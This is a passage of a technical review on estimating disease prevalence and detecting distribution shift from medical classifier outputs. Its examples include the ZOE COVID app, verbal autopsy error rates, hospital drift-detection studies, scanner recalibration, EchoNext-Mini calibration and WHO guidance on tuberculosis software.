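Self-selection among app users could introduce a separate error. *App-based COVID-19 syndromic surveillance and prediction of hospital admissions*, a study of the Swedish version, notes that people with symptoms may have been more likely to join, which would inflate the estimate. The researchers excluded each participant's first seven days of data to reduce this effect.

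In 2021, vaccination changed the symptoms people reported and the make-up of the app's users, and ZOE revised its method several times. The published figures for new cases used swab results as well as symptoms, so they are not a pure test of output-based estimation, but they show how such estimates can go wrong in live use.

ZOE's *How we calculate COVID-19 incidence has changed and rates have now reduced* (February 2021) explained that some after-effects of vaccination resembled COVID-19. Uninfected people had therefore begun to report symptoms that the app associated with infection. ZOE had estimated about 14,000 cases and feared that the decline in infections had stopped. The estimate fell to about 9,000 after ZOE stopped counting known after-effects in the first three days after a vaccination. A new scanner can cause a similar error by making healthy patients' images look diseased.

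ZOE's next revision raised its estimate of daily new cases from 1,615 to 2,782 by calculating rates separately for vaccinated and unvaccinated contributors, according to *COVID estimates revised after change to methodology* (2021). By May, 89% of the app's contributors had received at least one dose, compared with 67.3% of UK adults. Vaccinated people were less likely to test positive, so the contributors no longer represented the population. Better error rates for the classifier would not have fixed this, because the problem was who supplied the data.

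In July, ZOE reported that new cases had reached a plateau, then withdrew the claim a week later. *COVID estimates updated as more people are being vaccinated* (2021) attributes the apparent plateau to reliance on a small number of unvaccinated contributors. The revised method showed cases still rising. The ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2021) supports the revision, reporting that the share of people in England testing positive continued to increase in the week ending 24 July. By October, so few unvaccinated contributors remained that ZOE changed its method again, as *Future-proofing our COVID estimates* (2021) describes.

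ZOE could make the first two corrections because its users also recorded their vaccinations. It could not have told from the predicted probabilities alone whether a rise in symptoms came from infections or vaccines.

### Causes of death in different countries

Public health researchers have also measured how a classifier's error rates vary between countries. In places where few people die in hospital, governments estimate what share of deaths each disease causes using verbal autopsy, in which interviewers ask relatives what symptoms the person had before dying and a computer program assigns a cause.

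Verbal autopsy programs make many mistakes, so researchers correct the death totals with a multi-cause version of the confusion-matrix estimator. The error rates come from a smaller group of deaths for which doctors also examined tissue samples taken with minimally invasive methods. *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* is a guide to the method.

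Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, tested the assumption that one set of error rates holds everywhere. They compared the causes of death assigned by the program InSilicoVA with tissue-based diagnoses for 570 newborn deaths in six African and Asian countries. The program's sensitivity varied substantially between countries, especially for infections and for complications during birth.

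With five causes of death, there are 20 separate error rates to estimate per country, and the data averaged fewer than four deaths for each combination of country, true cause and assigned cause. The researchers therefore looked for a simpler pattern. In their basic model, the program recognises true cause i with probability aᵢ. Otherwise it picks a cause at random, choosing cause j with a fixed probability αⱼ, called its pull, whatever the true cause was:

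sensitivity for cause i = aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × αᵢ

chance of calling cause i cause j = (1 − aᵢ) × αⱼ

This needs only nine numbers instead of 20, and it described the average pattern of errors well. For example, InSilicoVA had a strong tendency to predict prematurity. A fuller version of the model lets the rates differ between countries. For a cause with an average sensitivity of 50%, the fitted values imply that sensitivity has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between countries.

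Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, extended the comparison to three programs, seven countries and 2,459 deaths of newborns and young children. For newborns, the sensitivity of one program, EAVA, for sepsis and related infections ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya. If EAVA never gave this label wrongly, dividing South Africa's count by Kenya's sensitivity would give only about a fifth of the true number of deaths from these infections.

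Part of the variation arose because EAVA checks causes in a fixed order, with sepsis near the bottom. In a group of 61 newborns who had died of these infections, 37 met its criteria for sepsis, but it assigned sepsis to only two. The other 35 also met the criteria for a cause higher on the list, such as pneumonia or prematurity. EAVA's sensitivity for sepsis therefore depends on how often infected newborns have other conditions, which can differ between countries.

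Missing data also affected the recognition of oxygen deprivation at birth, for which EAVA requires the number of minutes before the baby first cried. This answer was missing for 7 of the 20 deaths from birth complications that EAVA wrongly attributed to prematurity in Kenya, and for 11 of 17 in South Africa. A change in how staff conduct interviews could therefore alter the estimated causes of death even if the true causes stayed the same.

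Researchers can know that error rates vary between countries without knowing the rates in a new country. In the 2023 study, Pramanik and colleagues left out one country at a time and predicted its error rates from the others. The model that allowed for differences between countries gave much the same central predictions as the model that assumed none. Its main advantage was wider, more realistic uncertainty intervals.

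The choice of error rates matters because the corrections can be very large. Across 1,192 newborn deaths in Mozambique, the three programs combined attributed 26% to sepsis and related infections. When Pramanik and colleagues corrected for error rates estimated specifically for Mozambique, the share rose to 58% (95% interval 47% to 68%). An earlier correction with pooled error rates had also raised the estimate.

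Neither result has been checked independently, because nobody took tissue samples from the people whose deaths were recorded in the national survey. *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates of Children and Neonates* reports that corrected estimates fit the Mozambique data better, but a better fit does not confirm that the estimated national shares are correct. According to the 2026 study, researchers cannot verify whether the error rates apply to deaths that lack reference diagnoses.

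### Why resampled images gave better results

Godau and colleagues estimated prevalence accurately from data in 30 resampled imaging tasks. Similar estimators were unreliable in the dengue study. The most important difference is that random resampling in the imaging tasks changed only prevalence, whereas moving from Vietnamese children to Malaysian adults in the dengue study also changed what the patients were like.

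Another difference is that the error rates in a resampling experiment come from the same dataset as the test images, whereas Lu and colleagues had to apply each model's error rates from one country to data from another. The verbal-autopsy results suggest that such rates can differ widely even when the same program processes answers to a standard questionnaire.

The blood-cell study comes closest to separating these effects, because it resampled its test sets as well. Even with the mix of cell types controlled, the correction did not work on images from another scanner and laboratory. These results are not exactly comparable with those of Godau and colleagues, because the studies used different networks and measures, and the blood-cell study did not report how far its estimated mixes were from the true ones.

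Classifier accuracy may explain some of the remaining gap. The dengue models used only three measurements and separated the two groups imperfectly, so a small change in the patients could cause a large error in the estimate. The same change would cause a smaller error with a more accurate image classifier. But the blood-cell classifiers were almost perfect on their original scanner, and that did not prevent errors on the new scanners.

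## Monitoring classifier outputs for shifts in hospitals

The dengue and blood-cell estimates were unreliable because more than prevalence had changed. A hospital could more easily use an output shift test, which checks whether its classifier's outputs have changed at all and does not require diagnoses. If they have changed, staff would then have to find out why. Two retrospective Canadian studies ran such tests on hospital records covering the first wave of COVID-19 to see whether they would have raised an alarm.

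### Chest X-rays in Mississauga

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults. Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, took the X-rays between January 2016 and December 2020. The classifier looks for 14 findings, including pneumonia, and software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports.

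For the main test, a second network compressed each X-ray into 512 numbers, and the researchers added the classifier's 14 outputs to the list. They then compared groups of X-rays using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that is close to zero if the lists in both groups have the same distribution and grows as the groups diverge. To get a p-value, they repeatedly pooled the two groups, split them at random and counted how often the random split gave a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

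In the pandemic analysis, each comparison used 500 X-rays from one 30-day window and 500 from an earlier window, with a 30-day gap between the windows. The average AUROC across findings hardly changed during the first wave. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

The test detects changes with some delay because, just after a change, most of the X-rays in a 30-day window still come from before it. The researchers also widened the window whenever it held fewer than 500 X-rays, as sometimes happened early in the pandemic, which adds to the delay. Because both windows move forward together, the alarms stop once both lie after the change. An alarm therefore means that patients differ from those of about two months earlier, not that they differ from the developers' patients. A slow rise in prevalence over a year might never trigger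 an alarm.

The alarm also does not show that a change in prevalence caused it. Kore and colleagues report that a previously uncommon pattern of lung shadows became frequent while fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. COVID-19 was a new disease for this classifier, so the label-shift assumption did not hold. The test pools image features with outputs, so it could raise an alarm even if the outputs had not changed.

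Kore and colleagues conclude from the stable AUROC that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. But the AUROC could not have revealed a change in prevalence anyway. In simulated changes of patient mix, they also tracked precision, the F1 score and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. All of these were less sensitive than the tests that used no diagnoses. They suspect that the Brier score did poorly because the classifier was badly calibrated to begin with.

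### Deaths on Toronto wards

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The paper's model uses 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, to predict each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. It does not diagnose a disease, so the death rate again stands in for prevalence.

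The researchers call part of their method a "black box shift estimator" (BBSE), the name of the confusion-matrix estimator in machine learning. But they used only the model's outputs, in an MMD test that can signal a shift but does not estimate the new death rate.

Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with the years before it. They did find shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, when they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time. The result depended on the window because an average over several months can hide a surge of a few weeks.

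A hospital that tests a short window of data every day will get false alarms. The replay ran from March 2019 to August 2020, or about 537 overlapping windows. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 27 would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. Chance is a less likely explanation for April 2020 because the timing matches the lockdown, but a hospital monitoring in real time would not always have such an obvious event to compare with.

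Other alarms had little to do with how ill the patients were. At one hospital, the outputs shifted after doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). An upgrade of a third test, troponin, caused no detectable shift at two other hospitals. Subasri and colleagues found that only some shifts coincided with changes in the share of patients who died.

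The alarms in this study triggered retraining on recent patients with known outcomes rather than a prior-shift correction. The paper reports that retraining raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. This is hard to believe because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, and the paper gives values between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnosis groups. Retraining may have helped, but probably by much less.

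### How many patients an alarm takes

The number of patients needed to detect a change depends on how much it affects the classifier's outputs. The table gives the number needed in each of two windows for an 80% chance of an alarm, using the example classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It assumes a simple comparison of the shares of patients flagged in the two windows, at the 5% significance level, and a department that takes 50 X-rays a day.

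| Change in prevalence | Change in share flagged | Patients per window | Days per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.4% to 4.8% | 24.3% to 13.4% | about 200 | 4 |
| 4.8% to 8.9% | 13.4% to 16.2% | about 2,400 | 48 |
| 4.8% to 6.8% | 13.4% to 14.8% | about 9,700 | 194 |

Comparing recent patients with a very large, fixed reference set would roughly halve these numbers. Even so, a department could need several weeks to notice that the prevalence of a rare disease had almost doubled.

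Kore and colleagues tested how many X-rays are needed to detect a shift by enriching one group of X-rays with a particular kind of patient. In the most direct test, they replaced part of the group with X-rays of men. With 500 X-rays in each group, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half. With 4,000 in each group, it fell below 0.05 once they replaced 40%. If men were half of the original patients, that would raise their share to 70%. Yet 500 X-rays were enough to detect the first wave of COVID-19, so the disease must have altered the images and outputs far more than a large change in the sex ratio did.

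Sensitivity also varied between kinds of patient. With 4,000 X-rays per group, the combined test detected a rise in the share of patients aged 18 to 35 from 6% to about 11%, but the share of patients over 65 had to rise from 62% to about 73% before the test detected it. The test detected extra inpatients (57% of the original patients) more easily than extra outpatients (19%), so rarity does not fully explain the difference between ages. A test on the outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined one.

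*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) reports similar simulations on 130,486 retinal photographs. One method applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to a diabetic retinopathy classifier's outputs. It detected a shift towards patients with co-morbidities every time with 100 images, and a shift to images of unusable quality with about 50. It could not detect a shift in patients' sex.

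Missing the shift in sex ratio may matter little. The classifier found 66% of the cases that needed referral in both women and men, so the shift would barely alter its overall sensitivity. Another method, which trains a new network to tell the two groups of images apart, did detect the shift, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so in 79% of trials. Koch and colleagues did not vary the prevalence of retinopathy itself.

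### Tracing an alarm to prevalence

Monitoring the images as well as the classifier's outputs may help to distinguish a new scanner from an outbreak. In simulations by Roschewitz and colleagues, the test on outputs was the best at detecting changes in prevalence, but it caught fewer than 5% of changes in the sex ratio of chest X-ray patients. Tests on general image features were better at detecting changes in the sex ratio and worse at detecting changes in prevalence. The best features came from networks trained without diagnostic labels, even when the training images were everyday photographs rather than medical images.

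Roschewitz and colleagues built a procedure on this contrast, and published a revised account of it in 2025. It requires a reference set of images with known diagnoses and a batch of new images without them:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs on the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each class, and compare the image features with an MMD test. Tighten the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. If no test is significant, report no shift.
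2. If any test is significant, estimate the new prevalence from the outputs.
3. Resample the reference set to the estimated prevalence.
4. Compare the image features of the resampled reference set with those of the new images.
5. If the features still differ, compare the outputs again as well.

The last two comparisons decide the verdict.

| Image features after resampling | Outputs after resampling | Verdict |
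|---|---|---|
| Match | Not needed | Prevalence shift only |
| Differ | Differed before, match now | Prevalence shift and another change |
| Differ | Still differ, or never differed | Another change only |

The procedure estimates the new prevalence by class probability matching, which finds the prevalence at which reweighting the new patients to resemble the old population gives back the old prevalence. This condition is algebraically the same as the one the maximum-likelihood estimator satisfies. The estimate therefore needs calibrated outputs and assumes label shift, which the rest of the procedure is supposed to check.

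With 500 new images, or 250 mammography examinations of four images each, the procedure correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of changes in scanner or sex ratio, and 75% of mixed shifts. The earlier figure of 85% for prevalence shifts came from the 2024 version, which included another set of chest X-rays. The false alarm rate in the detection step stayed near the intended 5%, except on the mammograms, where it was somewhat higher. At 5%, a hospital that ran the procedure every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

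All of these shifts were created by resampling. In the 2025 tests, prevalence rose from 4% to 20% or 30% on chest X-rays and went from 78% to 65% or 100% on retinal images, so the smallest of these changes was 13 percentage points. The classes on the mammograms were levels of breast density, not the presence of cancer. The 91% is an average for large changes that satisfied the label-shift assumption, and it is a poor guide to how the procedure would perform on a rise from 4.8% to 8.9%.

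The decision rule can also report a prevalence shift when prevalence has not changed. In the earlier scanner example, prevalence stayed at 4.8%, but extra false alarms produced an estimate of 8.9%. Resampling the reference set to 8.9% prevalence would make its flagged share match the new one. If the rest of the score distribution also matched, the procedure would report a prevalence shift combined with another change. It would avoid this mistake only if the scanner altered the scores in a way that no change in prevalence could reproduce.

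Many of the simulated scanner changes did not test this, because they barely affected the outputs. On the mammograms, the output test detected only 25% of the changes in scanner mix, while nearly all of the feature tests detected at least 80%.

Small batches can lead to a wrong verdict of "prevalence shift only". That verdict depends on a test finding no significant difference between image features, and with few images the test may miss a real difference. Roschewitz and colleagues found that detecting subtle shifts required larger test sets.

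The reliability of a verdict depends on which changes are common at the hospital, much as a classifier's PPV depends on prevalence. Suppose that only one shift in ten is a pure prevalence shift and the rest are changes of scanner or patient mix, of which the procedure misidentifies 13%. In the worst case, it would label all of these misidentified changes as prevalence shifts, and only 44% of its "prevalence shift only" verdicts would be correct.

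### Output alarms when no diagnosis has changed

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested how often image changes alone set off an alarm. They took 2,000 test chest X-rays from a public dataset and altered them in 30 ways, applying changes such as blur, noise, contrast and rotation at three levels each. They then ran two existing classifiers on the altered images. Using the same X-rays throughout kept the diagnoses the same. Each alarm test compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones.

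The researchers also artificially changed the image features in a way that could not affect the outputs. The last layer of each network adds up 1,024 of these features with fixed weights, so some combinations of changes cancel out in every sum.

| New data | Alarms from image features | Alarms from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images (60 combinations of alteration and classifier) | 97% | 52% |
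| Unaltered images (60 comparisons) | 5% | 7% |
| Features changed, outputs unchanged (6 tests) | 100% | 0% |

A hospital that read the output alarms in that 52% of cases as changes in disease prevalence would have been wrong every time. Most output-based prevalence estimates would also have shifted, because they are calculated from the same outputs. Milder alterations still triggered the output test in 45% of cases, so the result was not limited to extreme distortions.

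The alterations were made by computer, and Badea and colleagues do not claim that they reproduce what happens when a hospital replaces a scanner. The two classifiers also had AUROCs of only 0.733 and 0.714 on this dataset, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers kept both and later repeated the experiment with two other networks, which had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772. Output alarms occurred in 36 of those 60 combinations.

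An alarm did not prove that performance had worsened, either. In 22 of the original 60 combinations, the altered images happened to give better-calibrated probabilities by one standard measure of calibration error. The average change in the classifier's predicted probabilities was the most accurate predictor of how much the Brier score would worsen. Its typical error was less than half that of always guessing the average worsening. For changes in AUROC, it did worse than always guessing the average change.

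The third row of the table is another reason to be cautious about the feature test. A hospital that installs new equipment will probably get a feature alarm whether or not the change affects the classifier's outputs. In the procedure of Roschewitz and colleagues, such an alarm would rule out the verdict "prevalence shift only" even if a change in prevalence were the only thing affecting the outputs.

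### A scanner correction that can erase a real change

A hospital can also mistake a change in prevalence for a change of scanner, and software can make the same mistake automatically. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, an earlier paper led by Roschewitz, describes a correction that makes the outputs from a new scanner follow the same distribution as those from the old one. An image whose score is at the 90th percentile on the new scanner receives the score that was at the 90th percentile on the old one, so the hospital can keep its cut-off.

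The correction worked well on stored screening mammograms. For one scanner absent from the training data, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) rose from 0.295 to 0.651. For two others, the index hardly changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 women's examinations from the new scanner were enough to make the correction. The method does not change the AUROC.

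The method assumes that prevalence stays roughly the same, which was plausible here because cancer was present in 1.8% to 2.5% of the images in each of the four screening datasets.

If prevalence changes instead of the scanner, the correction makes matters worse. For example, if prevalence fell from 20.4% to 4.8%, matching the old output distribution would still flag 243 of every 1,000 patients (24.3%), although only 48 of the 1,000 would have the disease. Even if the classifier found every case, only 20% of alarms would be correct, compared with 29% without the correction.

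The correction would also hide changes in prevalence. If the hospital kept refitting it to recent patients, the adjusted outputs would always have the old distribution, so an output shift test on them would detect no change and an output-based prevalence estimate would remain at 20.4%. Anyone who wants to monitor prevalence would need to store the original outputs.

The paper recognises the risk. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the reference set to that prevalence before matching. If the hospital does not know why the outputs have shifted, the paper advises against automatic correction and suggests waiting a few days so that staff can look for other causes.

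Because the method treats each scanner separately, a hospital with several scanners can also compare them to help identify the cause of a shift. An outbreak should raise the flagged share on all of them, while a software update to one scanner should affect only that scanner. This comparison works only if staff send similar patients to each scanner.

### Monitoring in live use

A limited search of research papers found no hospital that estimates prevalence from a diagnostic classifier's outputs and uses the estimate to adjust the classifier in live use. The search did not cover manufacturers' documents or news reports, so such a system may exist. The ZOE symptom app published live estimates of COVID-19 prevalence, but they were not used to adjust a hospital classifier.

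*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest hospital example, a platform installed at two UK National Health Service trusts to monitor commercial chest X-ray software. It ran on stored X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, so this was a simulation inside real hospital systems. For each finding, a control chart accumulated evidence, scan by scan, that positive outputs had become more or less frequent than expected from the patients' age and sex.

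The charts for one manufacturer's product signalled too many positive outputs for one finding and too few for two others. The charts for the other product gave one signal, for too many masses in the centre of the chest. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. They call too many positive outputs "over-finding" and too few "under-finding". These terms suggest a software error, but a real change in the patients would produce the same signals.

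The researchers designed the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive output. For the example classifier at a prevalence of 4.8%, doubling those odds would raise the flagged share from 13.4% to 23.6%. Prevalence would have to rise to about 19% to cause that increase alone. A fall in prevalence alone could not halve the odds, because the flagged share would have to drop to 7.2% and the classifier flags 10% of patients even when nobody has the disease. Smaller changes can also trigger such a chart, but they take longer.

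The study did not estimate prevalence or test any corrective action. The researchers also lost the output data from the second trust because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted them too late. A hospital that discovered a problem after two months would have had no outputs from when the problem began.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes live monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms that the Mayo Clinic in the United States developed itself. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images, so there is no disease prevalence to estimate from their outputs. Staff track how often each algorithm runs, how often it fails, the scanner settings and the patients' demographics.

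This monitoring has uncovered practical faults. The weekly count for one algorithm fell to zero because someone had changed the label that scanners attach to a type of image, and the images no longer reached the software. Another algorithm kept failing on the large, finely sliced images from a new kind of CT scanner. The system also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears. These records could help interpret shifts in a diagnostic classifier's outputs, although Cook and colleagues do not use them that way. If an output alarm occurs in the same week that a new scanner appears, the scanner may have caused the shift, so the alarm is only weak evidence that prevalence has changed.

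Luis and colleagues mention similar programmes at Stanford and at Unilabs, a diagnostics company. They say these programmes track technical reliability, performance and how readers use the software. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* mentions Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology service for monitoring how algorithms perform in practice. According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, radiology departments currently monitor such software after the fact, by comparing its outputs with labels radiologists assign by hand.

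*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that BBSE can estimate a shift without new diagnoses, but has its own assumptions and limitations. To detect a change in prevalence, the paper proposes a statistical test that compares diagnoses from before and after deployment. This takes fewer diagnoses than checking whether the link between images and disease has changed, because only the share of patients with the disease matters.

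## Correction with known prevalence or local labels

Instead of inferring prevalence from a classifier's outputs, a hospital can take a figure from published data or confirm the diagnoses of a sample of its own patients. Output-based estimation is worth using only if it is more accurate than the published figure, or nearly as accurate as the local sample for less work. A recent test of an electrocardiogram model suggests how well the two alternatives can perform.

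### Probabilities that were too high everywhere

EchoNext-Mini uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), the patient's age and sex, and a few standard measurements to estimate the probability that an ultrasound scan would show structural heart disease. It gives a separate probability for each of eleven conditions, such as aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and a twelfth for having any of them. It is a research release, but the larger EchoNext model has FDA clearance, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*.

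Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, ran EchoNext-Mini on the stored records of 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. Aortic stenosis had a prevalence of 5.1%, but the mean predicted probability was 40.4%. The model overestimated the probability of all eleven conditions. For each one, its predictions had a worse Brier score than assigning every patient the local prevalence.

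The model already overestimated the probability of aortic stenosis at the New York hospital where its developers had trained it, so the move to Boston did not cause the overestimation. Otabor and colleagues ran the model on 5,442 test ECGs from the New York hospital, where the prevalence was 5.3% and the mean prediction was 34.3%. The Boston results alone look like an extreme prevalence shift, as if aortic stenosis had been eight times as common among the developers' patients.

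### How balanced training creates a false prevalence shift

When a disease is rare, a network can achieve a low training error by giving nearly everyone a low score. Some developers prevent this with class-balanced training, which gives the diseased and healthy groups equal total weight. The network's probabilities are then right for an artificial prevalence of 50%.

The prior-shift correction can undo this. At a prevalence of 50% the population odds are 1, so the old prevalence drops out of the formula. With z for the network's log-odds, as before, and p for the real prevalence, this leaves

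new z = z + log[p / (1 − p)]

The added term is the logit of the prevalence p, which is −2.94 when p is 5%. This lowers a score of 50% to 5% and a score of 90% to 32%.

The old prevalence in the formula is the artificial 50%, and the published training prevalence of aortic stenosis, about 5%, belongs there as the new prevalence. A hospital where about 5% of patients have the condition might mistake the published figure for the old prevalence and conclude that no correction was needed. Its mean prediction would then stay near 40%.

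The same mistake would make a maximum-likelihood estimate badly wrong. With 5% entered as the old prevalence, a score of 40% would count as multiplying the odds of disease by almost 13, when a 40% score from a network balanced at 50% in training is mild evidence against disease.

Otabor and colleagues attribute the overestimation to the released model, but do not name class-balanced training as the cause. They point to the model's last layer, which adds a constant (a bias) to each output's log-odds. All twelve biases are within 0.05 of zero, although the most common condition in the training data was over sixty times as frequent as the rarest. If the outputs were on the scale of real prevalence, each bias would be close to the logit of its condition's prevalence. The near-zero biases are suggestive but not conclusive, because a network can also build such an offset into its other weights.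 *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026) describes the training data in detail and does not mention class weighting.

The success of the correction is better evidence for the balancing explanation. On the New York test ECGs, adding the logit of each condition's training prevalence cut the mean absolute calibration-in-the-large across the twelve outputs from 0.251 to 0.014. A different fault would have had to roughly match the size of the correction for each of eleven conditions by coincidence. The output for any structural disease also fits the explanation. It was nearly calibrated before the correction, which raised its mean prediction slightly. That happens only if the training prevalence was above 50%, and balancing would have changed that output very little.

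### Local diagnoses and Platt scaling

The published training prevalences also worked fairly well in Boston, where the mean absolute error across the twelve outputs fell from 0.270 to 0.023. Otabor and colleagues compared this with Platt scaling, which uses local diagnoses to fit a slope a and an intercept b:

new z = a × z + b

The fit is an ordinary logistic regression of the diagnoses on the network's log-odds. The prior-shift correction is the special case in which the slope a is 1 and the intercept b is calculated from the known prevalences. For two classes, the affine recalibration described earlier has the same form.

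The table compares the two methods on some of the Boston results. Brier skill is 0 for a program that gives every patient the local prevalence and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Condition | Prevalence | Mean prediction, as released | Mean prediction, prior shift | Brier skill, prior shift | Brier skill, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% | 0.054 | 0.054 |
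| Leaking mitral valve | 8.8% | 37.4% | 7.9% | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| Weak left ventricle | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% | 0.202 | 0.235 |
| Weak right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 0.038 | 0.135 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% | −0.059 | 0.006 |
| Any structural disease | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 0.252 | 0.253 |

Local diagnoses added no measurable benefit for aortic stenosis. After the prior-shift correction, the mean prediction was still about twice the true prevalence for a weak right ventricle and nearly four times the true prevalence for fluid around the heart. Otabor and colleagues found that Platt scaling had the largest advantage where local prevalence differed most from training prevalence.

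Part of the gap may come from calculating prevalence per ECG rather than per patient. The training data can include several ECGs from one patient, as Elias and Finer note, whereas the test data include only each patient's latest. If people with heart disease have more ECGs, the per-ECG prevalence will be too high for a hospital that counts patients.

Platt scaling was also fitted on a number of diagnoses that few hospitals could match. Otabor and colleagues split the patients into five groups and corrected each group with a formula fitted on the other four, so every fit used about 36,700 diagnoses. A hospital with 500 diagnoses would have about three patients with fluid around the heart, far too few to fit a slope. The study did not test the intermediate option of keeping the slope at 1 and using the hospital's own prevalence in the prior shift.

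### What the outputs would have suggested

Figures from Otabor and colleagues allow a rough check of prevalence estimates based on classifier outputs, although they did not make such estimates themselves. Aortic stenosis was about equally common in the New York test data and in Boston, but the mean score was 6.1 percentage points higher in Boston. To estimate the change in prevalence, the "soft" confusion-matrix estimator divides this difference by the gap between the mean scores of diseased and healthy patients. That gap cannot exceed 1, so the estimated Boston prevalence would have been 11% or more, at least double the true figure.

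Three other conditions were less common in Boston but had higher mean scores there: a weak left ventricle, a weak right ventricle and raised pressure in the lung arteries. An output-based prevalence estimate would have moved in the wrong direction for all three. The Boston patients were older, with a median age of 68 compared with 64 in the New York data, and many probably had ECG abnormalities unrelated to the condition being predicted. For aortic stenosis, the published training prevalence gave a mean prediction within half a percentage point of the true prevalence, without any information from Boston.

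### Where to get the prevalence

A published prevalence is only useful if it describes the patients whom the classifier will score. The World Health Organization's 2021 toolkit for tuberculosis software, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, uses a national prevalence of 0.3% in one worked example and a prevalence of 20% among people referred to a city tuberculosis clinic in another. Correcting that clinic's scores to the national figure would make every patient's estimated odds of disease 83 times too low. Published figures also go out of date quickly in an epidemic. Even correcting with the exact local prevalence improved results for only 20 of the 28 pairs of dengue cohorts.

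A labelled local sample estimates prevalence directly, so staff need not judge whether an existing figure applies. They choose recent patients at random, regardless of their scores, and determine who has the disease. The table gives the precision of the prevalence estimate if 5% of the sample have the disease. The last column is for the patient whose probability was 60% at a prevalence of 20.4% and would be 24% at exactly 5%.

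| Labelled patients | Patients with the disease | Standard error | 95% interval for prevalence | Patient's corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1.5 points | 2.7% to 9.0% | 14% to 37% |
| 500 | 25 | 1.0 point | 3.4% to 7.3% | 17% to 32% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.5 points | 4.1% to 6.0% | 20% to 27% |

Two hundred diagnoses leave a wide range of plausible prevalences, but they are enough to rule out a prevalence of 20% or to show that a mean prediction of 40% is badly wrong.

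With the example classifier, one diagnosis adds about as much precision to the prevalence estimate as five unlabelled outputs, even if the confusion-matrix estimator uses exact error rates. If those rates come from the earlier validation set of 1,000 patients, 200 diagnoses give about the same precision as an unlimited number of outputs, and the estimate from diagnoses does not depend on the label-shift assumption.

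The classifier's outputs can still make labelling more efficient. Staff could diagnose 100 patients whom the classifier flagged and 100 whom it did not, instead of 200 chosen at random, then weight each group's result by its share of all patients. In the example, this lowers the standard error from 1.5 to about 1.1 percentage points. The estimate stays valid if the scanner or the patients have changed, because staff use the outputs only to select patients, not to diagnose them.

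Diagnoses from existing records also need checking. In the Boston records, doctors had filled in the severity field for aortic stenosis in only 11.5% of scans, and the basic rule counted a blank as no disease. When Otabor and colleagues added measurements of blood flow and valve area, they found 278 more patients with the condition. Without these patients, the recorded prevalence would have been about 4.5% instead of 5.1%.

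### WHO's advice on tuberculosis software

Official advice on local adjustment is most detailed for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The software scores each image, and people who score above a threshold get a sputum test. WHO has recommended such software since 2021 for people aged 15 and over. *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, a 2025 notice reposted by EATG, reports that six products had met WHO's standards.

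The accuracy of software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays varied substantially between settings, even for the same product at the same threshold. WHO therefore considers it essential to calibrate the threshold for each product, setting and population. Its toolkit lists prevalence as one of several reasons. Prevalence is typically below 5% in community screening and 10% to 20% among people who come to a clinic. Cases found in the community also tend to be milder, HIV changes how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray, and other lung diseases are more common in some places. A correction for prevalence alone would not account for these differences.

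Prevalence still strongly affects the workload. If a product had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity in both settings, finding one case would take about 17 sputum tests at 2% prevalence and about three at 15%.

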